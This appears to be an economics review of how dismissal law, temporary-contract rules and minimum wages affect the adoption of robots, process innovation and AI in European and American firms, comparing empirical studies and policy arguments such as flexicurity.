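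The best explanation is that the two studies of dismissal law estimated different things. If a strict law reduced robots by 30% in steady industries and by 10% in volatile ones, Presidente's method would give a positive β₁ because volatile industries would lose fewer robots. A comparison of whole countries would still show fewer robots under strict law. Traverso and colleagues found this pattern, except that the reduction varied with an industry's capital intensity rather than its volatility.

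Presidente's results fit this explanation only partly. The main analysis found no significant effect of dismissal law apart from its interaction with volatility. In the version with corrected margins of error, β₂ is −2.3 for manufacturing, which would allow strict law to reduce robots in steady industries. For all industries it is +9.9, which would mean that a reform the size of Finland's multiplies robots per employee elevenfold in an industry with no volatility. An effect that large is not credible, which suggests that the average effect of dismissal law cannot be estimated reliably from the 2017 data.

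The choice of countries is a possible explanation, but neither team tested it. Traverso and colleagues included Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia, where robot use and dismissal law may be related differently. Their result holds when they compare countries with similar legal traditions, which counts against this explanation but does not rule it out.

The years each study covers may matter more, because the early robot data are poor. Before about 2004, the robot federation often did not record which industry received a shipment. Presidente estimated the missing figures from each industry's share of shipments in other years. Traverso and colleagues considered that method questionable for this kind of study and used data starting in 2006. Rerunning the 2017 analysis on only the later data would show how much its results depend on the estimated figures.

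The use of logarithms could help explain the conflict. In a log model, going from 1 robot per thousand workers to 2 counts as much as going from 50 to 100. In Traverso and colleagues' model, it counts one-fiftieth as much. A law that encouraged many industries to buy their first few robots but discouraged large purchases by car makers could therefore produce both results, though this is conjecture. The choice between counting all robots in use (the stock) and newly bought ones (the flow) probably does not explain the conflict, because Presidente's later paper used both measures and found the same pattern.

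Presidente also divided robots by current employment, so if strict rules reduce hiring, the ratio rises even when a firm buys no robots. Traverso and colleagues avoided this problem by using the 2006 workforce in every year. The problem is too small to explain the whole conflict between the studies, since a 5% fall in employment would raise the ratio by only about 5%.

The measure of dismissal law cannot explain it either, because both teams used the Cambridge scores. Both found that the effect of labor institutions varies by industry, but which feature of an industry matters is less clear. When Presidente's later study included both sunk costs and capital intensity, only sunk costs had a significant effect. Capital intensity may be a rough stand-in for how much of its investment a firm could lose.

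Traverso and colleagues suggest that strict rules could come to encourage robot adoption as the machines improve. In their fullest model, β₃ rose from 4.0 in 2006–2011 to 6.2 in 2011–2016, which they interpret as a sign that robots had become better substitutes for people. But β₁ also fell from −14 to −24, so the capital intensity at which strict rules would start to encourage robot adoption rose slightly, from 3.5 to 3.8. Both coefficients may have grown in magnitude simply because firms bought more robots in the second period.

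### New products or new processes

Robots are a small part of what firms change. Manera and Uccioli studied innovation more broadly using a European survey of firms with at least ten employees. Firms report whether they have introduced a new or much improved product in the past three years and, separately, whether they have introduced a new production process. Internet banking would count as a new product, and automation equipment or new software as a new process.

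Process innovation is often, but not always, meant to save labor. Among innovative firms that considered lower labor costs irrelevant, 48% had introduced a new process and 80% a new product. The share with a new process rose from 65% among firms that gave labor costs low importance to 80% among those that gave them high importance, while the share with a new product fell.

The study covers manufacturing in 18 countries, five of which greatly loosened their rules on temporary contracts. Before the reforms, about 67% of innovative firms in those five countries had introduced new products, and about 28% had introduced only new processes. In the long run, the reforms raised the share with new products by 10 percentage points and lowered the share with only new processes by 10 points. The total share of firms that innovated hardly changed.

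The share of innovative firms with any new process did not change much either. Firms apparently gave up process innovation when it was their only project, but continued it when a new product required it. This fits the idea that looser rules weakened the incentive to cut labor costs.

The effects took at least five years to appear. Manera and Uccioli suggest this is because firms had to wait for permanent staff to leave before hiring more temporary workers, were reluctant to abandon nearly finished projects, and could not adopt new technology until it had been invented. The change was largest among firms with 10 to 49 employees, perhaps because large firms can afford both kinds of innovation at once.

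A shift of business toward industries that develop more products explains little of the result. The ratio of process innovators to product innovators fell by about 25 percentage points, and changes in the mix of industries would normally account for less than half a point of that. When Manera and Uccioli assigned the reforms to random countries and dates, only 1.6% of these imaginary reforms produced a result as strong as the real one.

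Five reforming countries is still a small number, and three of them, Greece, Italy and Portugal, also loosened protection for permanent staff in the same period. The estimates are broadly similar without those three, but that leaves only Germany and Sweden as reformers. Those three countries also went through the euro debt crisis during the study period, which could have changed what their firms invested in.

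### Temporary contracts and permanent staff

Manera and Uccioli studied the rules on temporary contracts because they changed more than the rules for permanent staff. Between 2000 and 2016, yearly changes in the OECD score had a standard deviation of 65.5 percentage points for temporary contracts and 2.4 for permanent staff. In Italy, a 2001 law let employers justify a temporary contract with a general reason instead of one from a restrictive list, and the country's score fell by 27%. Across the five countries, the temporary share of manufacturing employment rose by 30% to 50% of its earlier level, though the estimate is imprecise.

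Such a reform lets a firm hire without taking on the cost of dismissing a permanent employee, but it does not reduce that cost. It therefore affects a vacancy more directly than the job of someone with ten years' service.

Their theoretical model relies on this difference. A firm chooses its permanent staff in advance and uses temporary workers when demand is unexpectedly high. If the law limits temporary work, the firm gains more from making its permanent staff productive enough to meet the extra demand, so it prefers process innovation. If temporary workers are easy to hire, the firm gains more from improving its product, because it can hire enough people to make it.

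In this model, process innovation makes permanent employees more productive rather than directly replacing them. Manera and Uccioli cite research by Cingano and colleagues, who found that investment in capital per worker and the number of long-serving employees both rose after dismissal protection increased. TUAC similarly argues that secure, long-term employment encourages investment in firm-specific skills. A new process can thus save labor while the firm keeps its existing permanent staff, and the workers who lose out are mainly temporary.

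Manera and Uccioli also repeated the analysis with reforms that loosened protection for permanent staff and found no significant effects. Those reforms were smaller, so the result is weak evidence that dismissal protection makes no difference.

Manera and Uccioli's result is hard to reconcile with another finding by Traverso and colleagues, who estimated that strict limits on temporary contracts are associated with fewer robots. The coefficients, between −24 and −37, are similar to those for dismissal law. If strict limits encourage firms to concentrate on new processes, one might expect more robots. However, robots are only one kind of process innovation, and a firm could respond with software or a redesigned production line. Manera and Uccioli's design is also stronger because it follows countries through reforms.

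### Dismissal law and patents in the United States

Rulings by American state courts provide better evidence on dismissal protection itself. Between 1973 and 1995, courts in some states adopted a "good-faith exception" to at-will employment, which exposed employers to lawsuits if they dismissed people without just cause. *Shielding Firm Value* (Bena, Ortiz-Molina and Simintzi, 2019) compared firms based in those states with firms elsewhere, before and after the change, and used the wording of patent claims to separate new methods from other inventions.

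Process innovation rose by 6.1% to 8.9% relative to firms in other states, while other innovation did not change materially. The increase became significant after four years and was larger in industries where labor makes up more of total costs. UBC Sauder's *Employee protections can lead companies to innovate — and shed jobs* (2022), which summarizes the published version, gives a wider range of 6.1% to 13.4%.

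Judges adopted the exception while deciding individual cases, so it is less likely than a statute to reflect lobbying by firms planning to automate. Bena and colleagues also found no effect on a firm when only neighboring states adopted it, which makes a regional economic boom an unlikely explanation.

They then divided firms by how well the firms had innovated before the change. The better innovators reduced employment and used more capital per worker, while the others made no significant adjustment. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that dismissal protection can lead firms to substitute capital for workers. It does not show whether the firms dismissed people or stopped replacing those who left. Bena told UBC Sauder that managers "think twice before hiring the next person" when dismissal is difficult, and that over five or ten years a firm could design a factory that needs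 half the staff.

Patents are an imperfect measure of labor saving. For example, Bena and colleagues describe a Ford method for controlling the temperature inside a car as a process innovation, but it doesn't replace any workers. They also cite a study by Bai, Fairhurst and Serfling, which found that employment protection reduced investment at the average firm. The extra automation may therefore have come from a minority of firms able to develop it, while others invested less.

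Another explanation for the extra patents is that secure employees are more inventive. Acharya, Baghai and Subramanian (2014), in *Wrongful Discharge Laws and Innovation*, argue that once a project has succeeded, an employer can threaten to dismiss the inventor and so take the inventor's share of the gains. Protection against unfair dismissal removes that threat, so employees put more effort into risky projects. The paper reports increases of 12.2% in patents and 18.8% in citations to them. The good-faith exception had a significant effect only in industries that innovate heavily.

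Bena and colleagues tested this explanation by looking at firms whose leading inventors mostly worked in other states, where the exception in the firm's home state did not protect them. Process innovation still rose at these firms, so greater effort by secure inventors cannot fully explain the increase, though it may explain part of it.

Acharya and colleagues cite a rise in patents per employee as part of their evidence that employees worked harder. But if innovative firms cut their workforce, as Bena and colleagues found, that ratio would rise even if nobody worked harder. Patents per dollar of research spending also rose, which a smaller workforce does not explain as easily.

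### Who innovates, and for which workers

Average innovation can rise even when some firms innovate less. *Penalizing the Underdogs?* uses similar American court decisions and finds that employment protection reduced innovation by firms that had fallen behind their competitors. These lagging firms produced fewer radical inventions, which require a firm to replace old skills with new ones. This fits Bena and colleagues' finding that good innovators coped best with the new rules.

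Multinational companies seem to divide their research along similar lines. In *Employment Protection Legislation, Multinational Firms and Innovation*, Griffith and Macartney found that these companies place more innovative activity in countries with strict protection, but more of their technologically advanced work in countries with lenient protection. They argue that job security encourages employees to invest effort, while advanced projects are more likely to require changes in staff. In *Labor Laws and Innovation*, however, Acharya, Baghai and Subramanian studied changes in national dismissal laws and found that stricter laws increased innovation and economic growth, especially in sectors that innovate heavily.

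Regulation may also influence which workers new technology affects. Alesina, Battisti and Zeira's *Technology and Labor Regulations* (2018) combines a theoretical model with empirical evidence. Traverso and colleagues quote its conclusion that labor regulation shifts technology toward low-skill sectors, while deregulation shifts it toward high-skill ones. Industrial robots fit this pattern. A likely reason for it is that many labor rules raise the cost of low-paid workers most, so firms have more to gain by automating their jobs.

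If AI followed the same pattern, countries with lenient labor rules would lead in using it for law, finance and programming, while countries with strict rules would use it mainly for call centers and clerical work. But "labor regulation" here covers more than dismissal law, and dismissal law on its own can make highly paid staff the most expensive to replace.

### From robots to AI

Firing costs make large reorganizations less attractive, and this finding is the most likely to apply to AI because firms often have to reorganize to save money with it. Traverso and colleagues' negative estimate for robots is therefore a reason to expect slower AI adoption under strict rules, and Canton's survey evidence on AI supports the same expectation.

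Presidente's result for volatile industries is harder to apply to AI. AI's greater flexibility should strengthen the effect, but older information technology resembles AI more closely than robots do, and the evidence on it gives this theory less support. Presidente cites Bartelsman, Gautier and De Wind, who found that strict protection reduces the size and growth of industries that rely on information technology. Presidente also cites Cette and colleagues, who found that strict protection increases investment in machinery and equipment but not in information technology. Presidente argues that computers are a poor measure of automation in factories, but acknowledges that they would be a better one in services, where much of the work exposed to AI takes place.

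The patent studies cover invention, which is concentrated in fewer firms for AI than for other automation. A car maker can design its own production line, but most firms buy AI models from a few developers. Portugal's dismissal law has little influence on what an American developer builds, but it can affect which products Portuguese firms buy and how they reorganize work around them. The choices that Manera and Uccioli measured are therefore a closer guide than patents.

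The delays of four to seven years in these studies may also be shorter for AI, since a firm can buy a finished system instead of inventing one. But waiting for permanent staff to leave still takes as long as before. A study that finds no effect on employment a year or two after firms adopt AI could therefore be too early to detect one.

Manera and Uccioli's result also shows how a count of firms using AI could miss the effect of labor law. One insurer might use AI to settle claims with fewer people, while another uses it to offer a policy that nobody could previously price. A change in the law could move firms from the first use to the second without changing the count, since both kinds of firm are adopters.

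## Dismissal protection and the adoption of AI

The robot studies suggest that strict dismissal law should slow the adoption of AI. Two studies from 2026 tested this directly, and both found less AI use where the law is stricter. Neither followed a country through a change in its law, so it is hard to separate the effect of the law from the effects of other things strict countries have in common.

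### AI, cloud computing and digital security

Canton matched firms' answers in a 2025 Eurobarometer survey to their country's OECD score for collective dismissals. The table gives the results for the 12,096 firms in the regressions. Each number is an average change in the probability that a firm uses the technology.

| | AI | Cloud computing | Digital security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter dismissal rules | −0.095 | −0.019 (not significant) | −0.099 |
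| Start-up | +0.171 | +0.098 | +0.093 |
| Scale-up (fast-growing firm) | +0.032 | +0.025 | +0.022 |

On the OECD's usual scale of 0 to 6, −0.095 means that one extra point of strictness goes with a 9.5-percentage-point lower chance that a firm uses AI. That is a very large difference, since Canton puts the share of Dutch firms using AI at only about 13%, so the score may reflect more than the law.

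Canton's explanation is that AI is worth less to a firm if the reorganizing that goes with it is expensive. Moving files to a cloud provider changes few jobs, and the coefficient for cloud computing is close to zero. Canton also reports a weak or absent link for the Internet of Things (machines and sensors that share data over a network).

The pattern by firm size also fits this explanation. AI use rises with firm size more steeply in lenient countries than in strict ones, so the gap between the two groups is widest among large firms, which have the most staff to reorganize. If a shortage of venture capital explained the gap, it should mainly hold back young firms. But other rules, such as those on works councils, also burden large employers more, and Canton's comparison cannot separate their effects from that of dismissal law.

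Start-ups are 17 percentage points more likely than other firms to use AI. Much of that lead is probably unrelated to dismissal, because start-ups are also 9 to 10 points ahead in cloud computing and digital security. The other 7 or 8 points could equally reflect the advantage of having no established workforce to rearrange or the number of start-ups that sell AI products.

### What a reorganization costs

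Coatanlem and Coste calculated the figure of 2.6 years' salary per affected worker in the Netherlands from the accounts of listed companies. They divided the staff-related cost of each restructuring plan by the number of layoffs, and then by the company's average salary. The chipmaker Infineon, for example, reported a cost of €140 million for 500 layoffs in Germany in 2024, or €280,000 per person. Its average salary was €67,000, so each layoff cost about 50 months' pay.

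Each country's average covers only plans with more than 100 layoffs and gives larger plans more weight. The table compares the results with the OECD's 2019 scores for individual dismissals.

| Country | Plans used | Average cost in months' salary | OECD score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 10 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| United States | 22 | 7 | 1.3 |
| United Kingdom | 13 | 18 | 1.7 |
| Germany | 18 | 31 | 2.2 |
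| Netherlands | 17 | 31 | 2.8 |
| France | 15 | 38 | 2.4 |
| Italy | 16 | 52 | 2.7 |

The two measures match only roughly. Denmark and the United Kingdom have almost the same score, but a layoff cost more than five times as much in the British plans. Canton used the score for collective dismissals, which should be a better guide to large layoffs, but that score also describes the rules rather than what firms end up paying.

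Costs also vary widely within a country. Dutch plans ranged from 0.6 months' salary at the bus maker Ebusco to 60 months at the supermarket chain Jumbo. Coatanlem and Coste attribute this mainly to temporary contracts, which about a third of Dutch workers have and which cost little to end. In Spain, telecom companies paid between 70 and 157 months' salary per layoff, while three smaller companies paid between 2 and 8. If larger companies generally pay more per layoff, that would help explain why Canton found the widest gap among large firms.

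These averages probably overstate what the law requires. Companies may pay people to leave voluntarily because they want to avoid lawsuits. They also have a reason to overstate restructuring costs, since this makes their ordinary operating results look better. If the people who leave earn more than the company average, dividing by that average inflates the figure further. Coatanlem and Coste say several of their own estimates exceed what they have seen in business.

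The Danish average, on the other hand, may be too low. Several Danish companies reported no restructuring cost, and Coatanlem and Coste counted their plans as costing nothing, including two at the drug maker Novo Nordisk that together cut 2,300 jobs. Better data would probably still show a large gap between Denmark and Germany, but its exact size is unknown.

### The problem with digital security

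The restructuring explanation does not easily explain the result for digital security. Firms do not usually reorganize departments or lay people off because they have bought better protection against hackers, yet the coefficient for digital security is slightly larger than the one for AI. Canton's article does not discuss why. The result also weakens the cloud comparison as a check, because cloud computing and digital security both need little reorganization, but only the cloud result fits the theory.

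A general digital lag in countries with strict rules does not fit the numbers either, since it should also reduce the use of cloud computing. One untested possibility is that AI and digital security both require specialists on the payroll, whereas a cloud provider lets a firm manage with fewer. Strict rules would then discourage adoption by making specialists riskier to hire. This would still be an effect of firing costs, but would have little to do with reorganizing existing staff.

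The small number of countries is a more basic limit. Canton covers more than 12,000 firms but at most a few dozen dismissal laws, and countries with strict laws could also differ from the others in management, business regulation or attitudes to new technology.

### Comparing industries within countries

Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, deal with part of this problem by comparing industries within each country. They used a Eurostat survey of firms with at least ten employees, covering 24 industries in 15 EU countries in 2021, 2023, 2024 and 2025. In simplified form, their regression is

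AI use = δ(EPL × churn) + other drivers + country, industry and year effects

EPL is the country's OECD score and churn is the industry's rate of job turnover. If strict law slows adoption by making staff changes expensive, the effect should be largest in industries with high churn, so δ should be negative. Cette and colleagues measured churn in the United States, because turnover in Europe partly depends on the dismissal laws they wanted to study.

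Suppose 20% of firms in a lenient country use AI heavily, in both high-turnover and low-turnover industries. In a strict country, 8% do in high-turnover industries and 14% in low-turnover ones. The strict country is therefore 12 points behind in high-turnover industries and 6 points behind in low-turnover ones. The country effect absorbs the 6 points common to both, whatever their cause, so only the additional 6 points in high-turnover industries are evidence about the law. A weak capital market or a cautious business culture could explain those additional points only if it reduced AI use more in high-turnover industries.

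The estimates of δ are as follows, with all variables in standard deviations:

| Outcome | 2021–2025 | 2025 only |
|---|---|---|
| Share of firms using no AI | +0.22 (not significant) | +0.31 (not significant) |
| Combined measure of seven AI technologies (eight in 2025) | −0.49 | −0.60 |
| Share of firms using at least three AI technologies | −0.54 | −0.70 |

By comparison, a one-standard-deviation increase in organizational capital, which mostly means investment in management, goes with a rise of 0.18 in the use of at least three technologies. But this comparison overstates the role of the law, because country and industry effects absorb much of the variation in EPL × churn, so a full standard deviation is probably larger than the differences from which Cette and colleagues estimated δ. The estimate of −0.70 for 2025 is also imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval just includes zero.

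Strict dismissal rules seem to have a clearer effect on how much AI a firm uses than on whether it uses any. This may be because a firm can try out a chatbot without changing anyone's job but has to reorganize before it can use AI in several parts of the business. The distinction is becoming more important because the average share of firms using at least three AI technologies rose from about 3% in 2021 to 15% in 2025.

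The result holds when Cette and colleagues replace turnover with the rate at which jobs end or with labor's share of output. It also holds when they leave out one country or industry at a time, and when they allow for shocks that hit a whole country or industry in a particular year. They control for product-market regulation, digital skills and support for research.

The original objection still partly applies because, as Cette and colleagues note, splitting their sample by turnover more or less separates services from manufacturing. The estimate may therefore partly reflect some other reason why service firms in strict countries are slow to use AI. They also fixed the dismissal scores at their level before the survey period, so they compared 350 combinations of country and industry rather than tracking how firms responded to a reform. They acknowledge that their methods reduce but do not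 eliminate the risk of reverse causality.

The design also cannot measure the average effect of dismissal law, a limitation it shares with Presidente's study of robots in volatile industries. If strict rules increased AI use everywhere but increased it less in high-turnover industries, δ would still be negative. Canton's comparison of whole countries makes that pattern unlikely. The two studies are more convincing together than either alone because their weaknesses differ somewhat.

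When firms in the Eurostat survey were asked why they don't use AI, they most often cited problems such as a lack of expertise, unsuitable data or incompatible equipment. The cost of reorganizing or dismissing staff was not among the eight reasons they could choose, though some firms may have had it in mind when they answered that AI was too expensive.

### The dispute over Europe's high-tech lag

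The political argument is mostly about investment in high technology rather than the adoption of AI. In *Time for a regulatory reset*, a chapter of its December 2025 *Economic Outlook*, the OECD called continental Europe's stricter employment protection "a potential key reason" for the region's lag behind the United States. It cited only one source for that sentence, *Cost of Failure and Competitiveness in Disruptive Innovation* (Coatanlem and Coste, 2024).

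They argue that most risky technology projects fail, and that a company will avoid starting one if it can't cheaply dismiss the staff of a failed project. Bartelsman, Gautier and De Wind had made a similar case about information technology in *Employment Protection, Technology Choice, and Worker Allocation*. In their model, firms choose between a safe technology and a risky one, and strict protection steers them toward the safe one because it raises the cost of dismissing workers if the risky one performs poorly.

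The 2024 paper estimated that restructuring costs were about ten times as high in countries with strong protection, such as those of Western Europe, as in countries with weak protection. A later and larger sample from the same authors implies a smaller gap for the most prominent comparison, with costs a little over four times as high in Germany as in the United States. The difference is still large, but the change shows how provisional the estimates were when the OECD relied on them.

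The OECD accepted that job security can encourage training, and asked for moderate, predictable rules rather than the abolition of protection. The summary of the *Outlook*'s advice to individual countries in *Regulating smarter* (Shin, Sivakumar and Westmore, 2025) covered business registration, product markets, insolvency, housing and trade, but not dismissal law. It added that deregulation "should not be the sole focus" of policymakers.

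TUAC (2025) replied on the day the *Outlook* came out that many countries invest little in AI whether their employment protection is weak or strong. This suggests that easier dismissal alone is not enough to create an AI industry. It does not show that strict protection is harmless, because a country may need several conditions at once, and flexible staffing could be one of them.

In May 2026 TUAC gave a fuller version of its own explanation, citing Europe's shortage of venture capital, America's strong research universities and decades of American public spending on research, including defense and space programs. TUAC pointed out that the OECD had itself earlier blamed Europe's financing problems. It also argued that how willing a firm is to take risks depends more on finance, management and ownership than on employment protection.

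The evidence on investment is now better than what the OECD had in 2025. *Why Europe lags behind in high-tech sectors*, by Bothner, Lopez-Garcia and colleagues, covers 25 EU countries from 2004 to 2019. High-tech sectors received about 17% of business investment in the EU in 2021, compared with 33% in the United States. The paper estimates that matching the best-performing EU country on employment protection would raise the average country's high-tech share by 7.6 percentage points. The corresponding estimates are 7.9 points for ease of starting a business and 4.6 points for quality of government.

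These estimates support the OECD's view that dismissal law matters, but they also show effects of similar size for several other factors. The evidence is weaker for AI specifically. The abstract attributes higher investment in AI-intensive sectors to flexible labor markets, but the detailed findings for those sectors mention only better government and simpler business rules.

TUAC's explanation works better for companies that build AI than for those that use it. Training a leading model takes a lot of capital, so Europe's shortage of venture funding is an obvious obstacle. But an established insurer does not need venture funding to get an AI system for its claims department. Capital markets alone don't easily explain the gap Canton found among large firms or the gap Cette and colleagues found between industries. Research funding may still matter for users, since Cette and colleagues found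 somewhat more use of several AI technologies where support for innovation was stronger.

### Less adoption does not mean less substitution

Even if dismissal law slows the adoption of AI, it may not save any jobs. That depends on what firms do with their staff once they have AI.

Aldasoro and colleagues estimated this using more than 12,000 firms in the EU and the United States. Successful firms are more likely to buy AI, so simply comparing users with non-users would be misleading. The researchers therefore used the adoption rate of similar American firms to predict whether each European firm would adopt AI. A European firm's recent success has little influence on whether similar American firms adopt AI, so the prediction should be largely free of that bias.

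They found that AI raised labor productivity by 4% on average and did not reduce employment in the short run. Firms gave each worker more capital to work with, and those that adopted AI paid higher wages. Medium and large firms gained the most, and Canton found that adoption in these firms was also the most sensitive to dismissal rules.

Taken at face value, the two sets of results imply that dismissal protection lowers productivity and, at least at first, saves no jobs. If Canton's coefficient is causal, a rule one point stricter means that 95 fewer firms use AI out of 1,000 with 100 employees each. If firms that use AI keep all their staff, the rule saves no jobs and lowers average productivity across the 1,000 firms by about 0.4%. If each of the 95 firms would have dismissed 10 people after adopting AI, the rule saves 950 jobs.

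The European data do not show which case is more realistic, because firing costs may be why firms using AI did not cut jobs. Where dismissal is expensive, a firm has little reason to adopt AI if the investment pays off only through layoffs. The firms that do adopt it will tend to be those that can profit from AI with their existing staff. Aldasoro and colleagues' result describes firms that adopted AI under European rules, so it may be a poor guide to what firms that held back would do if dismissal became cheaper.

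Employment can also hold steady while hiring falls. And a firm that avoids AI may lose customers to one that uses it, and its employees could then lose their jobs. A study of employment at adopting firms would not count those job losses.

### Danish-style flexicurity

Canton proposes moving toward flexicurity, a system that combines fairly easy dismissal with generous income support and help in finding new work, including retraining. Denmark is the standard example, and Canton counts Sweden as a milder one. Both use AI and similar technologies more than countries where restructuring is expensive. Flexicurity aims to protect the worker's income and prospects instead of a specific job. Society then carries some of the risk that now falls on the employer.

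Flexicurity lowers the firing cost, F, in the firm's decision. This makes firms more willing to adopt AI and to hire, but it also makes their current employees easier to replace. Flexicurity would therefore be the wrong policy for a government that wants to keep people in their present jobs, though one that mainly wants displaced workers to have an income and another job might accept the trade-off.

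Lowering F also frees the firm from paying for much of the harm a layoff does. One partial remedy, included in the OECD's *Outlook*, is to tie an employer's unemployment insurance contributions more closely to the benefits its former employees draw. The firm would still have a reason to avoid layoffs, but it would know the cost in advance. For a salary of €50,000, Coatanlem and Coste found a range of €2,500 to €250,000 per layoff in the Netherlands, so predictability alone could be worth a good deal to an employer weighing an uncertain investment.

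Coatanlem and Coste would limit the reform to high earners, arguing that engineers and researchers matter most for risky innovation and that most other workers would keep their protection. They point to Denmark, where private research spending rose sharply after its reform, but one country is weak evidence, and its experience concerns inventing technology more than using it. Their proposal would make well-paid analysts and programmers, whose work is among the most exposed to AI, cheaper to replace, while clerks and call-center staff would cost as much to dismiss as before.

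TUAC objects to weakening dismissal protection in general, mainly because of what happens to people after they lose their jobs. It cites OECD research which found that productivity grows when workers change jobs voluntarily, but that forced moves largely cancel out the gain. Another study it cites found that after Italy reduced protection in 2012, dismissed workers were less likely to find new jobs and earned less when they did, with young and vulnerable workers faring worst.

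Italy loosened its rules again in 2015 for firms with more than 15 employees. An OECD study found that productivity at those firms then rose by an average of 1% a year for five years, while the share of income going to workers fell by up to 0.7%. TUAC concludes that employers kept the gains, but the productivity result favors Canton's side of the argument. Neither Italian study tested easier dismissal combined with support on the Danish scale.

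TUAC observes that governments with weak growth and rising debt are drawn to labor reforms because they require little public money. That is true of making dismissal easier, but good unemployment benefits and retraining are expensive. An effective retraining service also takes years to build, whereas a parliament can cut severance pay with one vote. Dutch workers could therefore lose their present protection well before they had anything like the protection Danish workers have.

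## Minimum wages and automation

Unlike a firing cost, a minimum wage should encourage firms to automate both existing jobs and new ones. Studies of factories in several countries mostly support this, though the extra automation is probably small in absolute terms. The evidence is weaker for restaurants, where low pay is much more common.

### Robots on both sides of a state border

The main American evidence is *Minimum Wages and the Rise of the Robots* (Brynjolfsson, Li and colleagues, 2026), which links confidential Census Bureau data on manufacturers to customs records for 1992 to 2021. The sample covers roughly 240,000 single-plant firms, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Top AI economist who found ‘significant and disproportionate impact’ on entry-level jobs*. A firm counts as an adopter once it starts importing robots from countries such as Japan, Germany and Switzerland.

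The researchers' preferred test compares similar firms in adjoining counties on either side of a border. In that test, a 10% higher minimum wage was associated with 8.4% more robot adoption. The result held when the researchers controlled for firm size, age and industry, and for whether the firm's state has a right-to-work law, which bars contracts that make employees pay union fees. A separate state-level analysis gave a similar figure.

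Customs records miss some buyers. If a small manufacturer buys a Japanese robot from an American dealer, the dealer is the importer. The sample also leaves out companies with several plants, including the big car makers.

Economists disagree about the border comparison. Dube, Lester and Reich popularized it in 2010, when they used it to argue that minimum wages do not reduce restaurant employment. In *What's Across the Border?*, Jha, Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez (2026) repeated the 2010 analysis with commuting zones that cross state lines, which approximate a local economy better than pairs of counties do, and did not reproduce the original result. They concluded that pairing counties makes the employment effect of minimum wages look more favorable than it is.

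The robot estimate may have a similar bias. If the counties that raised their minimum wage were also growing faster than their neighbors, they would have gained both jobs and robots anyway, and the estimate would be too high.

### The effect in percentage points

The 8% increase is relative to the average adoption rate, so it does not mean that an extra 8 in every 100 firms bought robots. The abstract of *Minimum Wages and the Rise of the Robots* does not give the average rate, so the table shows the effect of an 8% increase at three possible rates. The lowest is the share of Turkish manufacturers that have ever imported a robot, and the other two are hypothetical.

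| Share of firms adopting robots | After a 10% higher minimum wage | Increase in percentage points | Extra adopters among 240,000 firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 0.16% | 0.01 | 30 |
| 1% | 1.08% | 0.08 | 190 |
| 5% | 5.4% | 0.4 | 960 |

Since most single-plant firms are small, and small firms rarely buy robots, the true figure is probably well under half a percentage point. If the effect grew in proportion to the wage increase, doubling the minimum wage would raise the adoption rate from 1% to 1.8%, but increases that large are rare and the effect might not grow proportionally.

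### China, Germany and Turkey

Fan, Hu and Tang's *Labor costs and the adoption of robots in China* covers 2008 to 2012. According to Lichtenberg, it found that a 10% higher minimum wage made firms more likely to adopt robots, with stronger effects at private firms and highly productive ones. After Germany introduced its national minimum wage in 2015, the plants most likely to respond with robots were those where many people did simple, routine manual work.

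In 2016 Turkey suddenly raised its minimum wage by 33.5%. Akgunduz, Aytun and Cilasun (2024), in *The Impact of Minimum Wage Shock on Robot Adaption in Turkey*, compared manufacturers by the share of their staff that earned the minimum wage the year before. A firm where half the staff earned the minimum faced a much larger cost increase than one where hardly anyone did, even in the same industry and province. If labor costs drive automation, the first firm should have become more likely to import robots.

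Across all firms, the minimum wage increase had no significant effect on robot imports. Only 716 of Turkey's 465,587 manufacturers had ever imported a robot, and most of the rest were too small to consider it. But among the 2,006 firms with at least 250 employees, 258 (about 13%) had done so. Large firms with many minimum-wage workers did respond to the increase, and medium-sized firms (50 to 249 employees) responded more weakly.

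The abstract reports that each additional percentage point in the share of staff on the minimum wage raised the probability of importing robots by 0.4% at medium-sized firms and 2.7% at large ones, though the main text gives 2% for large firms. It is unclear whether these figures are percentage points or changes relative to the usual rate. If they are percentage points, a large firm with ten points more minimum-wage staff would be 27 points more likely to import robots, which is hard to believe when only 13% of large firms ever had. If they are relative changes, the same firm would be about 3.5 points more likely to import them.

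Firm size matters because much of a robot's cost is fixed, since engineering and safety work cost about the same however many workers the robot replaces. Large firms also kept buying robots after their first. The response to minimum wages was stronger where more of the minimum-wage staff did routine work.

Firms in competitive industries also responded more. A manufacturer with many rivals cannot easily raise its prices to cover higher wages, so it has more reason to cut costs.

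In Turkey, only 4.8% of workers at robot-importing firms earned the minimum wage, compared with more than 40% of all employees. The firms that could afford robots were mostly not the ones that the wage increase affected most, which suggests a limit to how much minimum wages can influence robot use.

### Computers and touch screens

Information technology is a closer parallel to AI than robots are. Dai and Qiu's *Minimum Wage Hikes and Technology Adoption* found that American workplaces spent between $10,328 and $66,808 more a year on it after large increases in their state's minimum wage. Even the low end would buy a good deal of software for a small business. Employment fell slightly, and more so where firms had stronger reasons to automate.

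Dai and Qiu also mention the fast-food chain Wendy's, which began installing self-service kiosks in 2017 after its labor costs rose. Such stories are common, but they cannot show whether a company would have automated anyway.

McDonald's is a better test because its restaurants are so alike. Ashenfelter and Jurajda (2022), in *Minimum Wages, Wages, and Price Pass-Through*, collected crew wages and Big Mac prices from almost every McDonald's in the United States between 2016 and 2020. Restaurants facing a higher minimum wage did not adopt touch-screen ordering any faster. Instead, they raised prices by nearly enough to cover the extra cost. In the working-paper version, Ashenfelter and Jurajda estimated that a 10% higher minimum wage raised the price of a Big Mac by about 1.4%, and found no effect on how many restaurants opened or closed.

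The touch-screen result has a weakness that also matters for AI. If McDonald's headquarters decided to install the screens nationwide, restaurants in high-wage and low-wage states would have got them at about the same time. Rising wages could have prompted that decision, but comparing restaurants would not reveal their effect.

### Routine jobs and new inventions

Unlike these studies, *People Versus Machines* (Lordan and Neumark, 2017) examined what happened to the workers whom machines might replace. It used American survey data from 1980 to 2015 on people in automatable jobs, meaning jobs made up largely of routine tasks. After minimum wage increases, less-educated workers held a smaller share of those jobs. People already in them became more likely to end up out of work or in a worse job, and older manufacturing workers were among the most affected.

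Some higher-skilled workers gained. A factory with more robots, for example, needs people to service them. So a minimum wage can harm one group of workers while total employment hardly changes.

Lordan and Neumark observed jobs, not machines, so their results fit automation but could also reflect orders that factories lost because of higher wages.

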